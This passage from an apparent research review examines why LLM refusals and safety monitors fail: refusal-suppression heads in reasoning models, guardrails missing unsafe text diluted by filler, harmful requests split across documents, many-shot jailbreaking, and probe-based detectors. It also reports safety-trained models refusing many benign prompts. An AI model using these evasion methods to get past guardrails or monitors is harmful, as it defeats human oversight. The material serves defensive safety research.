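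In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose as the model read and reasoned, then plateaued at about the same level as in safer models. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff, and it was larger in deeper layers. Models with better safety training, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

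This pattern differs from the gradual decline that Zhao and colleagues measured as Qwen3-14B worked on a puzzle. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models here were reasoning about the harmful request itself, so its subject remained part of their reasoning.

The researchers interpret the high score during the reasoning as an intention to refuse, which something suppresses at the end. But every refusal in the probe's training data was a response to a harmful request, so the probe could score well by detecting harm. It might respond mostly to the harmful topic in the middle of the reasoning, and to the coming answer at the final token, where the researchers trained it. The score would then drop suddenly when a model was about to comply, even if the model had never been on course to refuse.

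Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this second reading in *When Thinking Backfires*. They built two probes for Qwen3-4B, one to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and another to tell harmful requests that the model refused from those it fulfilled. Within the chain of thought, the first probe still worked well, but the second probe's scores for refused and fulfilled requests overlapped. However, they averaged the scores over the reasoning tokens, which could hide a refusal signal that appears at only a few of them.

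*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* tested the effect of reasoning more directly by forcing two DeepSeek models to stop reasoning early and answer. The drop was smaller, and the models refused more often. Regardless of what the probe measures, the increase in refusals shows that something in the later reasoning made these models more likely to comply.

### Heads that suppress refusal

The closing template is nearly identical every time, so attention heads must carry any information about the request into it from earlier text. The researchers applied the probe separately to each head's output at the point where the refusal score drops. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

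The heads were chosen because they lower the refusal score, so removing them will almost certainly raise it. The effect on answers is therefore a more informative test. Ablating 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10%. For the two DeepSeek models, the share had been between 19% and 38%, depending on the model and the set of requests. Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate full answers at that level.

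This is stronger evidence than the head ablations of Zhao and colleagues, which measured only the refusal component. It also suggests a different failure, in which part of the problem seems to be that something pushes the model towards compliance. If long reasoning dilutes the refusal signal, removing heads that carry the signal should make the models less safe, as their experiment suggested, but here removing heads made the models safer.

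The evidence has limits that the researchers partly acknowledge. One head can serve several purposes, and other heads may compensate for its removal. Damaged text can also count as harmless. The suppression heads might carry the model's plan to be helpful, in which case they would matter for every answer, not just harmful ones.

The researchers also used the drop to choose training data, fine-tuning the models on the 700 examples, out of about 40,000, where the refusal score fell the most. Attack success on plain harmful requests fell from about 32% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Training on the full set lowered it to 2.5% and 1.0%, respectively. To show that repairing the drop caused the improvement, they would need to compare these results with training on 700 examples chosen at random.

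### Heads that support refusal

Yan and colleagues looked for heads that work in the opposite direction. They began with four Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched off, and measured how often each gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. All four did so more often with reasoning on. The rate rose from 15.39% to 22.94% in the 4B model and from 7.63% to 23.12% in the 32B model.

With reasoning off, the template still contains an empty pair of tags. In Qwen3-4B, the activations in the space between these tags separated requests the model would refuse from those it would fulfil. Some attention heads concentrated on this space when the model began its answer. For example, one head in layer 10 attended to it with reasoning off, but attended to the marker that opens the assistant's turn when reasoning was on. Yan and colleagues call such heads refusal attention heads and found the most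 influential ones in the lower layers.

Ablating these heads lowered the probe's refusal score more than ablating random heads did. But the published measurement comes from runs with reasoning switched off, and it doesn't count how many requests the model refused. The experiment suggests that these heads support refusal when the model doesn't reason. It doesn't establish that the model complies more often with reasoning on because these heads attend to something else.

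Their training experiments suggest that the kind of reasoning matters more than the amount. They fine-tuned eight models on two versions of solutions to mathematics problems, similar in length. One version contained shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and the other had them removed. In the four models with a conventional architecture, harmful answers became 12.85% more common on average after training on the version with shortcuts, and 2.94% less common after training on the version without them.

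They also offer a possible reason why ablation damages reasoning models so much. When they set the neurons most strongly associated with refusal to zero, harmful answers rose by 13.26% on average, and accuracy on mathematics fell by 18.19%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered mathematics accuracy by only 7.32%. If refusal and reasoning overlap this much in the network, removing one will often harm the other, which fits the 5–30% losses on reasoning benchmarks.

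### Small models and light requests

The experiments on refusal directions in reasoning models used open models with at most 20 billion parameters, many of them distilled. Distillation may affect the results, because a distilled model can learn the form of careful reasoning from its teacher without learning to base its answer on that reasoning. This would explain why a single opening sentence could determine the outcome in DeepSeek Llama-8B, while GPT-OSS-20B changed course more gradually. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show that distillation is the cause. Companies don't publish the unaltered reasoning of their most capable models, so outside researchers can't repeat the text-swapping experiments on them.

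These experiments put little load on the models, which read a short harmful request and reasoned about it. Their chains of thought therefore usually contained reasons to refuse or comply. A chain of thought about a long, unrelated puzzle may contain no such reasons, and refusal would then depend mainly on the activations, as it does in a chat model. The refusal direction could then have more control than it had in these experiments, if enough of the signal is left for the model to respond to.

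## What happens to safety features in long contexts?

A harmful request in a long document may be one sentence among tens of thousands of unrelated words. If dilution weakens safety, harmless filler alone should weaken it, even without a puzzle or a long chain of thought.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this idea. It tested guardrails, which are separate models that label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Most guardrails are open language models that developers have retrained for this task, so they may share weaknesses with chat models. But labelling a text is a different task from refusing a request, so we can't assume the results also apply to refusal by chat models.

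### Harmless filler and repeated text

Chen and colleagues took safe and unsafe texts from 17 benchmarks and padded them to eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. In one condition, they added harmless text from Wikipedia. In the other, they repeated the unsafe text until it reached the target length. Both methods make the text longer, but only adding the Wikipedia text reduces the share of it that is unsafe.

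The table shows how often 15 guardrails flagged unsafe text, on average. Strict and loose settings of the same model count as separate guardrails.

| Condition | Flagged at 256 words | Flagged at 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Unsafe text repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

If the second row measures the effect of length alone, length accounts for about a third of the drop with filler, and dilution for the rest. This split is rough, because repetition also gives a guardrail many chances to detect the same harm, which could hide some of the effect of length.

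The guardrails also flagged unsafe text more often at the very beginning or end of a prompt than in between. The difference was about 7 percentage points in prompts of 256 words and about 31 points in prompts of 16,384 words. At a given length, the unsafe text makes up the same share of the prompt wherever it sits, so its share can't explain the difference between positions.

Guardrails also varied a lot in how well they detected harm as texts got longer. Detection by GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell from 83.7% to 68.9%, while detection by WildGuard-7B fell from 86.4% to 0.1%. About 40% of WildGuard's outputs at the longest length contained no readable label and counted as errors, so poor judgement explains only part of its drop. Across all the guardrails, accuracy on safe texts fell by only 1.3 points on average, so long texts mostly caused them to miss harm.

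Detection by six of the guardrails also fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was conversations, computer code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia.

### From attention to the verdict

To find out why detection fell, Chen and colleagues looked inside those six guardrails at the last token of the input, where the model produces its label. They measured how much attention this token paid to the unsafe text, averaged over all heads and layers. They also measured the logit margin:

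margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

Here ℓ is a logit, the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. If the margin is positive, the guardrail labels the text unsafe.

When filler was used to lengthen the context, attention to the unsafe text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest length to the longest, and the average margin shrank in all six models. When repeated text was used instead, attention to the unsafe text rose, and the margins did not generally decline.

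The guardrails partly resisted dilution. Padding a text from 256 to 32,768 words cuts the unsafe passage's share of the words by a factor of 128, while attention to the passage fell by far less. The attention heads still focused disproportionately on the unsafe text, but not enough to keep the verdict the same.

Attention, margin and detection could all fall together only because each depends on length. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together after subtracting what a third predicts. With length as the third quantity, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and detection, and 0.56 between attention and detection.

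These correlations are consistent with attention affecting the margin and the margin affecting the verdict, but the researchers say they don't establish causation. The link between margin and verdict is true almost by definition, because the sign of the margin decides the verdict. The data also cover only six models at eight lengths each. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect lasting differences between models, since better guardrails may attend more to unsafe text at every length.

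Average detection fell by 17.9 points on the repeated texts, even though Chen and colleagues describe them as a case where attention, margin and detection all hold up. That average covers all 15 guardrails, so the drop may have come mostly from the nine whose internals the team didn't examine. If it didn't, something besides attention to the unsafe text must also weaken detection in long inputs.

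### Restoring attention to the unsafe text

Interventions provide better evidence. The six guardrails flagged 47.8% of unsafe texts padded to between 8,192 and 32,768 words. When Chen and colleagues let the models attend only to the unsafe text and the template, detection rose to 70.2%. When they instead let the models attend to an equal amount of filler, detection fell to 24.0%. Reducing the visible text therefore helped only when the unsafe part remained.

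The 24.0% also serves as a baseline, because the guardrails had no access to the unsafe text in that condition and most of those flags were presumably false alarms. If so, the unsafe text raised the flagging rate by about 24 points with all the filler visible and by about 46 points without the filler.

The second intervention targeted individual attention heads. The top 5% of heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention to unsafe text. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured unsafe text over filler. Multiplying these heads' attention to unsafe text by two, four and eight raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in an equal number of random heads lowered detection by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

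This rescue test on a guardrail shows that these heads are safety heads, meaning they contribute to detecting harm. But even the strongest setting recovered less than a third as much as hiding the filler did. The team also didn't ablate the heads, so we don't know whether detection depends on them.

The same heads already tended to favour the unsafe text in the general-purpose models that developers retrained to make the guardrails, including the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the longest length, however, each guardrail's most attentive heads gave the unsafe text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the original model's did. Chat models may therefore have the heads they need to find a harmful passage in a long text, but use them less strongly than guardrails do.

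### Two repairs and their costs

A guardrail in real use doesn't know where the unsafe text is, so it can't selectively amplify attention to it. Chen and colleagues tested two repairs that don't require knowing its location. In one of them, chunked detection, the guardrail checks the text in pieces of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if it flags any piece. This helps because each piece contains too little filler to dilute the unsafe text much.

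The other repair, attention-head sharpening, makes selected heads more selective. A head turns a score s for each token into an attention weight, and sharpening divides the scores by a number τ below 1:

weight of token j = exp(s_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k / τ)

In the earlier example of dilution, a head gave each harmful token ten times the weight of an ordinary one, but 20 harmful tokens among 10,000 ordinary ones received only about 2% of its attention. Setting τ to 0.5 squares the weight ratio, so each harmful token has 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, and their combined share rises to 2,000/12,000, or about 17%. Sharpening doesn't require labels for the harmful tokens, but it only works if the head already gives them more weight than ordinary ones.

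The researchers chose settings for each guardrail and text length, and applied the repairs only to texts that the guardrail hadn't flagged at first. The table shows the results for the six guardrails on held-out texts. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of unsafe texts that a guardrail flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Measure | No repair | Chunked detection | Head sharpening |
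|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Safe texts flagged by mistake | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to no repair | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Chunked detection removed most of the effect of length. Between the shortest and longest lengths, the F1 score fell from 82.7 to 40.2 without chunking, but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with it.

Splitting a text into more pieces causes more false alarms, because each piece is another chance to flag something harmless. When the researchers cut the longest texts into 64-word pieces, the guardrails flagged 75% of the safe texts. With 512-word pieces, they flagged 35%.

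Across five test sets, chunked detection raised the average score by 21.8 points and sharpening raised it by 12.6. Two of the sets contain only attacks, so false alarms can't lower the score on them. The gains also depended on the guardrail, with chunked detection adding 40 points for NemotronGuardV3 and none for PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust.

These repairs depend on the harm being in one place. If a harmful goal becomes clear only when a reader combines several harmless-looking passages, a guardrail that checks each piece separately will probably miss it.

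### Harmful requests that models must piece together

Fu and colleagues tested that situation in chat models. They scattered parts of a harmful goal through a document and, as a control, put the whole request in one place. The table shows the average share of safe answers from 15 models on 100 harmful requests.

| How the document presents the request | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
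|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| In parts that the model must combine | 55% | 43% | 42% |

The two rows differ by 45 points without filler and by 53 points at 64,000 tokens. Most of the failure therefore comes from having to infer the harm, not from the length of the document. Filler lowered the second row by 12 points at 16,000 tokens, and quadrupling the length to 64,000 tokens lowered it by only one more point. We would expect a larger second drop if safety depended only on the harmful text's share of the document.

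Results differed between models. When requests were split into parts, GPT-OSS-20B's average rate of safe answers fell from 89% without filler to 48% at 64,000 tokens, while Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking's rose from 44% to 60%. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, as its rate fell from 100% to 55% even when the request was stated outright.

GPT-OSS-20B could combine scattered information well enough, so an inability to put the parts together probably doesn't explain its failures on scattered requests. When Fu and colleagues scattered harmless goals in the same way, the model reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length. A model that couldn't put the parts of a request together should also be unable to fulfil it.

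The same check casts some doubt on the high scores for requests stated outright. When the document stated a harmless goal in one place, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 95% without filler to 75% at 64,000 tokens. If it overlooked harmful requests as often, it may have given some safe answers only because it missed the request. Partial answers also counted as safe, so the first row is not a refusal rate.

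Filler reduced GPT-OSS-120B's share of safe answers more when the model reasoned less. On scattered requests, 64,000 tokens of filler lowered the share by 60 percentage points at low reasoning effort and by 29 at high effort.

Additional safety training did not fully protect against harmful requests split into parts. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both responded safely 100% of the time when requests were stated outright, but only 82% and 55% of the time when requests were split up. On a separate test, they also refused 41% and 36% of benign prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

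Chat models thus handled a plainly stated request in a long document much better than the guardrails handled unsafe text. The tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but part of the reason may be that Fu and colleagues ended each prompt with a question about the inserted passages. To answer it, a model has to attend to those passages, including the harmful one, whereas a guardrail is given no such question.

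### Refusals by agents move in both directions

Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, often accumulate long contexts as they work. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main experiment, the padding was random tokens placed after the task description.

GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The rate drops to about 10% in the abstract but only halves in the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high at every length tested.

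The agents also got worse at ordinary work. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks at a length where it could barely complete any task, so the drop in refusals may reflect a general breakdown instead of a specific loss of safety.

Similarly, GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not mean that it became safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that models also declined to answer questions with false premises more often as the context grew. Refusal rates on harmful tasks in long contexts therefore need to be compared with those on harmless tasks, because a confused model may refuse both.

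A small share of the agents' refusals came only after they had started using their tools, when some harm could already have occurred. Hadeliya and colleagues report that this share grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. They could reach the models only through commercial services, some of which may apply their own safety filters, and couldn't examine the models' activations.

### Probes trained on short text

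Probes can show whether a model's activations still contain information about harm when the model reads a very long prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

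The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +10 each, ordinary tokens score −1 each, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. With 100 ordinary tokens, the average is (200 − 100)/120, or about +0.8, and the probe flags the prompt. With 10,000 ordinary tokens, the average is about −0.98 and the probe misses the prompt, even though the harmful tokens still score +10 each.

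Other probes take a weighted average, as an attention head does, or use the highest score from any part of the prompt. The table compares their errors.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest average within any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
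| Highest single token for each probe head | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probe in the third row was trained without long prompts, yet it missed only 3.0% of the long attacks. The harm signal was therefore still present in Gemini's activations, and the first two probes missed it because of how they combined the tokens. The signal should survive when the request comes before the code, because a model attends only to earlier tokens and the code can't change the activations at the request. But other requests came at the end or before the last block of code, and the low overall miss rate suggests that the signal usually survived there too.

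In the last row, the probe that used a weighted average failed on long prompts when trained on short ones, but worked when its training included long ones. Attention can evidently pick out a small harmful passage from a huge prompt if it has been trained to. The failure therefore looks as much like a mismatch with the training data as like unavoidable dilution in long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, which helps explain why developers might avoid it.

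Kramár and colleagues also asked whole Gemini models to classify the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. The guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested have at most 20 billion parameters, so the largest models may not decline as steeply.

All of this concerns detection, so it doesn't show that Gemini would still refuse at such lengths.

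### No causal test of refusal in long documents

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that ablates or steers a refusal direction while a chat model has a long document in its prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* comes closest. It found that the refusal component shrank over long reasoning for harmful instructions but barely changed for harmless ones. However, its ablation and steering experiments used only ordinary requests.

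The guardrail and probe results suggest that a chat model could detect harm at the request but lose much of that signal before its answer begins. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be convenient for testing this, because researchers have already steered its refusals on short prompts. A test could hide the filler from the model's attention heads, as Chen and colleagues did with guardrails, and check whether the signal and the refusals return together.

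## Do many-shot prompts disable safety features or outweigh them?

Unlike a long harmless document, a many-shot prompt gives the model a pattern to copy, because it is full of examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions. If the model then complies with a harmful request, the examples may have disabled its safety features, so that changing a feature no longer changes the answer. Or the examples may have outweighed the features, which still push towards refusal, but less strongly than the examples push towards compliance. Strengthening a feature would help only if the features had been outweighed.

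### Compliance and the number of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that five examples in the prompt had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, while 256 consistently led to harmful answers. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the harmful answer.

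The team also measured how probable a harmful answer was, which reveals changes even when the model almost never gives it. The average followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when the harmful answer is improbable and falls towards zero as that answer becomes likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly added examples lower it, and K is a floor.

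Suppose C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With 64 examples, the left side is 10/8 = 1.25. If safety training doubles C, an attacker needs 256 examples to get back to 1.25. If training halves α instead, the attacker needs 4,096. If training reduced α to zero, adding examples would have no effect.

Ordinary safety training raised C and left α roughly unchanged. Training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples had the same effect in tests with up to 30 examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, concludes that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

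Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack works through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. That would support the view that many-shot prompts outweigh safety features, since the examples wouldn't have to damage any safety mechanism. But different mechanisms can produce similar curves, and the team didn't track a safety feature inside the models.

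Dilution is a poor explanation for these results because the harmful examples make up most of the prompt. The content of the examples also mattered, since examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 answer requests about deception.

A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) showed that training can flatten the slope after all. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that end with an appropriate answer. On three of four test sets, adding examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth, the slope was at most half as steep as before. Fine-tuning essentially eliminated harmful answers at the longest prompts tested, which had 28 or 48 examples. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests.

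The difference may come from the length of the training attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained with up to 65 examples and tested with no more than 48, whereas the 2024 tests went well beyond the ten examples used in training. The flat slope might not continue to hundreds of examples. But the fine-tuned model kept its performance on a harmless in-context learning task, which shows that a model can learn to resist harmful examples without losing the ability to learn from harmless ones.

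### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for what happens when examples and steering act on a model together. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it should act out a certain persona (c) or that it shouldn't (c′). Given a prompt x, Bayes' rule says

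log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the log posterior odds, which are zero when the two hypotheses are equally likely and positive when the persona is more likely. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, their value before any examples. The second term is the evidence from the examples.

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier work found that language models learn from examples more slowly than this linear rate, following a power law. The researchers therefore multiply the evidence by a discount factor proportional to N^(−α), so the total grows as N^(1−α).

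Steering enters through a different argument. Suppose a simple linear classifier can read the persona from the model's activations. Its score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so adding m times a fixed direction changes the score by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. A shift that doesn't depend on the prompt acts like a change in the prior. The full formula is

log posterior odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

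Here b is the log prior odds without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), which gives an S-shaped curve. The model becomes more likely than not to give that answer once N passes

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

To test the formula, the researchers used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model and persona, they combined 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, with 29 steering strengths, and averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples.

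The formula fits each of these sets of 725 averages with only four adjustable parameters. On held-out data, the correlation between its predictions and the models' behaviour was 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. It also predicted the crossover point N* well, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97.

This was a fairly easy test of the evidence term. The researchers held out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, but they fitted the formula to data that included every number of examples they tested. The results therefore don't show that the formula can predict behaviour beyond 128 examples. High correlations are also easier to get when behaviour rises smoothly from near 0% to near 100%, as it did here.

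### A feature that still works and still loses

In an invented example, the log-odds of an unwanted behaviour are −4 + 0.5√N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt. The behaviour reaches a 50% probability at N = 64, where the log-odds are zero. If researchers then steer the model against the behaviour and subtract 2 from the log-odds, it takes 144 examples to reach 50%, because 0.5 × √144 = 6.

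| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Log-odds with steering | Behaviour without steering | Behaviour with steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 points |
| 16 | −2 | −4 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 10.1 points |
| 64 | 0 | −2 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 38.1 points |
| 100 | 1 | −1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 points |
| 144 | 2 | 0 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 points |
| 256 | 4 | 2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 points |

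Steering subtracts 2 from the log-odds in every row, so by that measure the direction is equally effective throughout. The last column still rises from 1.6 points to 46.2, then falls to 10.1. A researcher who compared only the results for 100 and 256 examples might conclude that the direction had lost most of its influence, when the examples had outweighed it.

Stronger steering would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose researchers use 256 examples and steer with a strength that normally lowers the behaviour's log-odds by 6 instead of 2. If the examples have only outweighed the direction, the log-odds fall from 4 to −2 and the behaviour's probability drops to 11.9%. If the examples have disabled nine-tenths of the direction's effect, the log-odds fall only to 3.4 and the probability is still 96.8%.

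In the persona experiments, steering kept working as examples accumulated, and its effect was close to additive. This is good evidence that, for those personas, the examples outweighed the steering rather than disabling it. In a side experiment, Bigelow and colleagues extracted the steering direction again with examples in the prompt, and it differed sharply from the original after a single example. The new directions also steered less when scaled to the same length. A direction found on a short prompt can therefore remain effective on a long prompt, even when the same method finds a different direction there.

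### From persona questions to refusals

The persona experiments tested whether models would agree with unpleasant statements by measuring the probability of one word, yes or no, whereas helping with a harmful request takes a whole answer. The researchers also chose questions on which they expected the models to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. By contrast, Anil and colleagues saw no levelling-off in Claude 2.0's answers to malicious requests in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens.

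The formula works beyond unpleasant personas. Its correlation was 0.96 on a task where the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, and 0.87 on traits that the models readily display. It also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) offers a possible link to refusal. It reports that persona prompts shift the refusal component in Llama-2 models, and that this component correlates with how often a jailbreak succeeds. The jailbreak wasn't a many-shot prompt, and the paper's correlations appear to rest on only about five data points each.

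Additivity also fails when steering is too strong. Beyond a certain strength, which varied between personas, the answers drifted towards 50–50 even in very long prompts. This could limit attempts to restore refusal. In the invented example, researchers would need to subtract more than 4 to make the behaviour unlikely at 256 examples. If the model breaks down before that point, steering can't outweigh the prompt even though it works at lower strengths, and the failure would look much like a disabled feature. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

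The formula describes behaviour without identifying where in the model the examples act. The researchers propose that examples move activations along the same persona direction as steering does. If refusal worked that way, harmful examples would lower the refusal component. But they could instead promote compliance through another route and leave that component high. The same S-shaped curves fit both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to measure the component as examples accumulate.

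### What happens inside the model

The closest published measurement comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They put 1 to 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request, recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, and plotted it on two axes computed from ordinary harmful and benign prompts. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations started among the harmful prompts and moved steadily towards the benign ones as they added examples. With 16 examples, the activations were all on the benign side.

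This suggests that the examples weaken the signal of harm itself, rather than only outweighing it. But the plot's two axes are the directions along which the ordinary prompts vary most, and these may not match the refusal direction. The plot also includes no harmless examples of the same length, so part of the movement might come from the prompt's length or format. The researchers did not intervene on the activations to test whether the movement causes compliance.

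They explain the drift as temporary fine-tuning, in which each example shifts the activations as a training step on the same text would. Their derivation assumes small changes, and the published formula for the shift averages over the examples instead of summing them. Read literally, the formula gives the direction of the shift but doesn't explain why more examples produce a larger one.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) raises a third possibility, that other features suppress a safety feature. It finds evidence of this in Qwen3-8B for six of ten candidate safety features under jailbreaks. A suppressed feature would show a weak signal, like one that had lost its input, but blocking the features that suppress it could restore the signal. The study covers jailbreaks in general, so many-shot prompts may work differently.

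*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) studies compliance by pruning weights from models and then testing them with 0 to 256 examples. As examples were added, harmfulness stayed nearly flat in two pruned Qwen models but rose in the unpruned versions. This fits the idea that examples work by driving a mechanism for producing harmful text. However, a model that can no longer write such text will resist the attack whatever the examples do to its safety features.

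*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* also identifies a scoring problem specific to many-shot prompts. A damaged model may repeat harmful text from the examples, and a classifier that checks only for harmful content will count the repetition as a successful attack.

No published study seems to measure the refusal component as the number of examples rises from zero to hundreds, or to ablate and add the refusal direction at each point. Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering against many-shot attacks, but the defence they recommend relies on fine-tuning and removing role markers from users' text. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) made a similar measurement in another setting, comparing the refusal component on the same harmful requests with and without access to tools. The component fell in four of five models, and a lower value predicted unsafe actions in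 all five. But the paper describes the refusal direction as only a partial mediator, so a clear fall under many-shot prompts might explain only part of the compliance.

### Defences in the prompt

Developers can also counter the examples by adding text to the prompt. In attacks with 205 examples and requests involving deception, Anil and colleagues cut the success rate from 61% to 54% by putting examples of refusal at the start. Placing warnings before and after the prompt cut it to 2%.

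Chen, Zhang and colleagues got a similarly large effect from a single example of refusal, provided it came after the harmful request. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on two standard sets of harmful requests.

| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle of the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
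| After the harmful request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The paper labels these as results for 32 examples, although elsewhere it gives the model's highest rate as 63.5%, reached with 64 examples. The defence still worked in prompts with as many as 256 examples. Adding the final refusal also barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests or how well it did on ordinary tasks. Without a defence, the attack succeeded only about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they had less room to improve.

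The belief-dynamics formula doesn't account for the importance of position, because it counts examples without regard to their order. In the invented example, adding one refusal to 64 harmful examples would lower the probability of the behaviour only from 50% to about 48%, wherever the refusal appeared. Text just before the answer evidently has a much larger effect than that. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the refusal example pulls the activations back towards the harmful region, but they plotted only their drift away from it. The example may have restored the model's signal of harm, or it may just have given the model a more recent pattern to copy.

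## When refusal fails, does the model still recognise harm?

How to repair a model that complies with a harmful request depends on whether it still recognises the harm. If a model under load no longer recognises harm, pushing it towards refusal will make it refuse harmless requests as well, because nothing inside it separates them from harmful ones. It first has to recognise the harm again, perhaps by restating the request in plain words. If it recognises the harm and complies anyway, developers could monitor its internal signal of harm or strengthen the link between that signal and refusal.

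### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a harmfulness feature, an internal signal of harm distinct from the signal to refuse. (This is a different team from the one behind *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*.) In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last template token before the answer. When they deleted the template tokens after the request, the models refused 59–85% of harmful requests, down from 96–100%, so those tokens help to produce refusals.

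Cases where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one help distinguish its recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. At the last token of the request, the model's activations grouped these cases by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, the grouping mostly followed whether the model refused.

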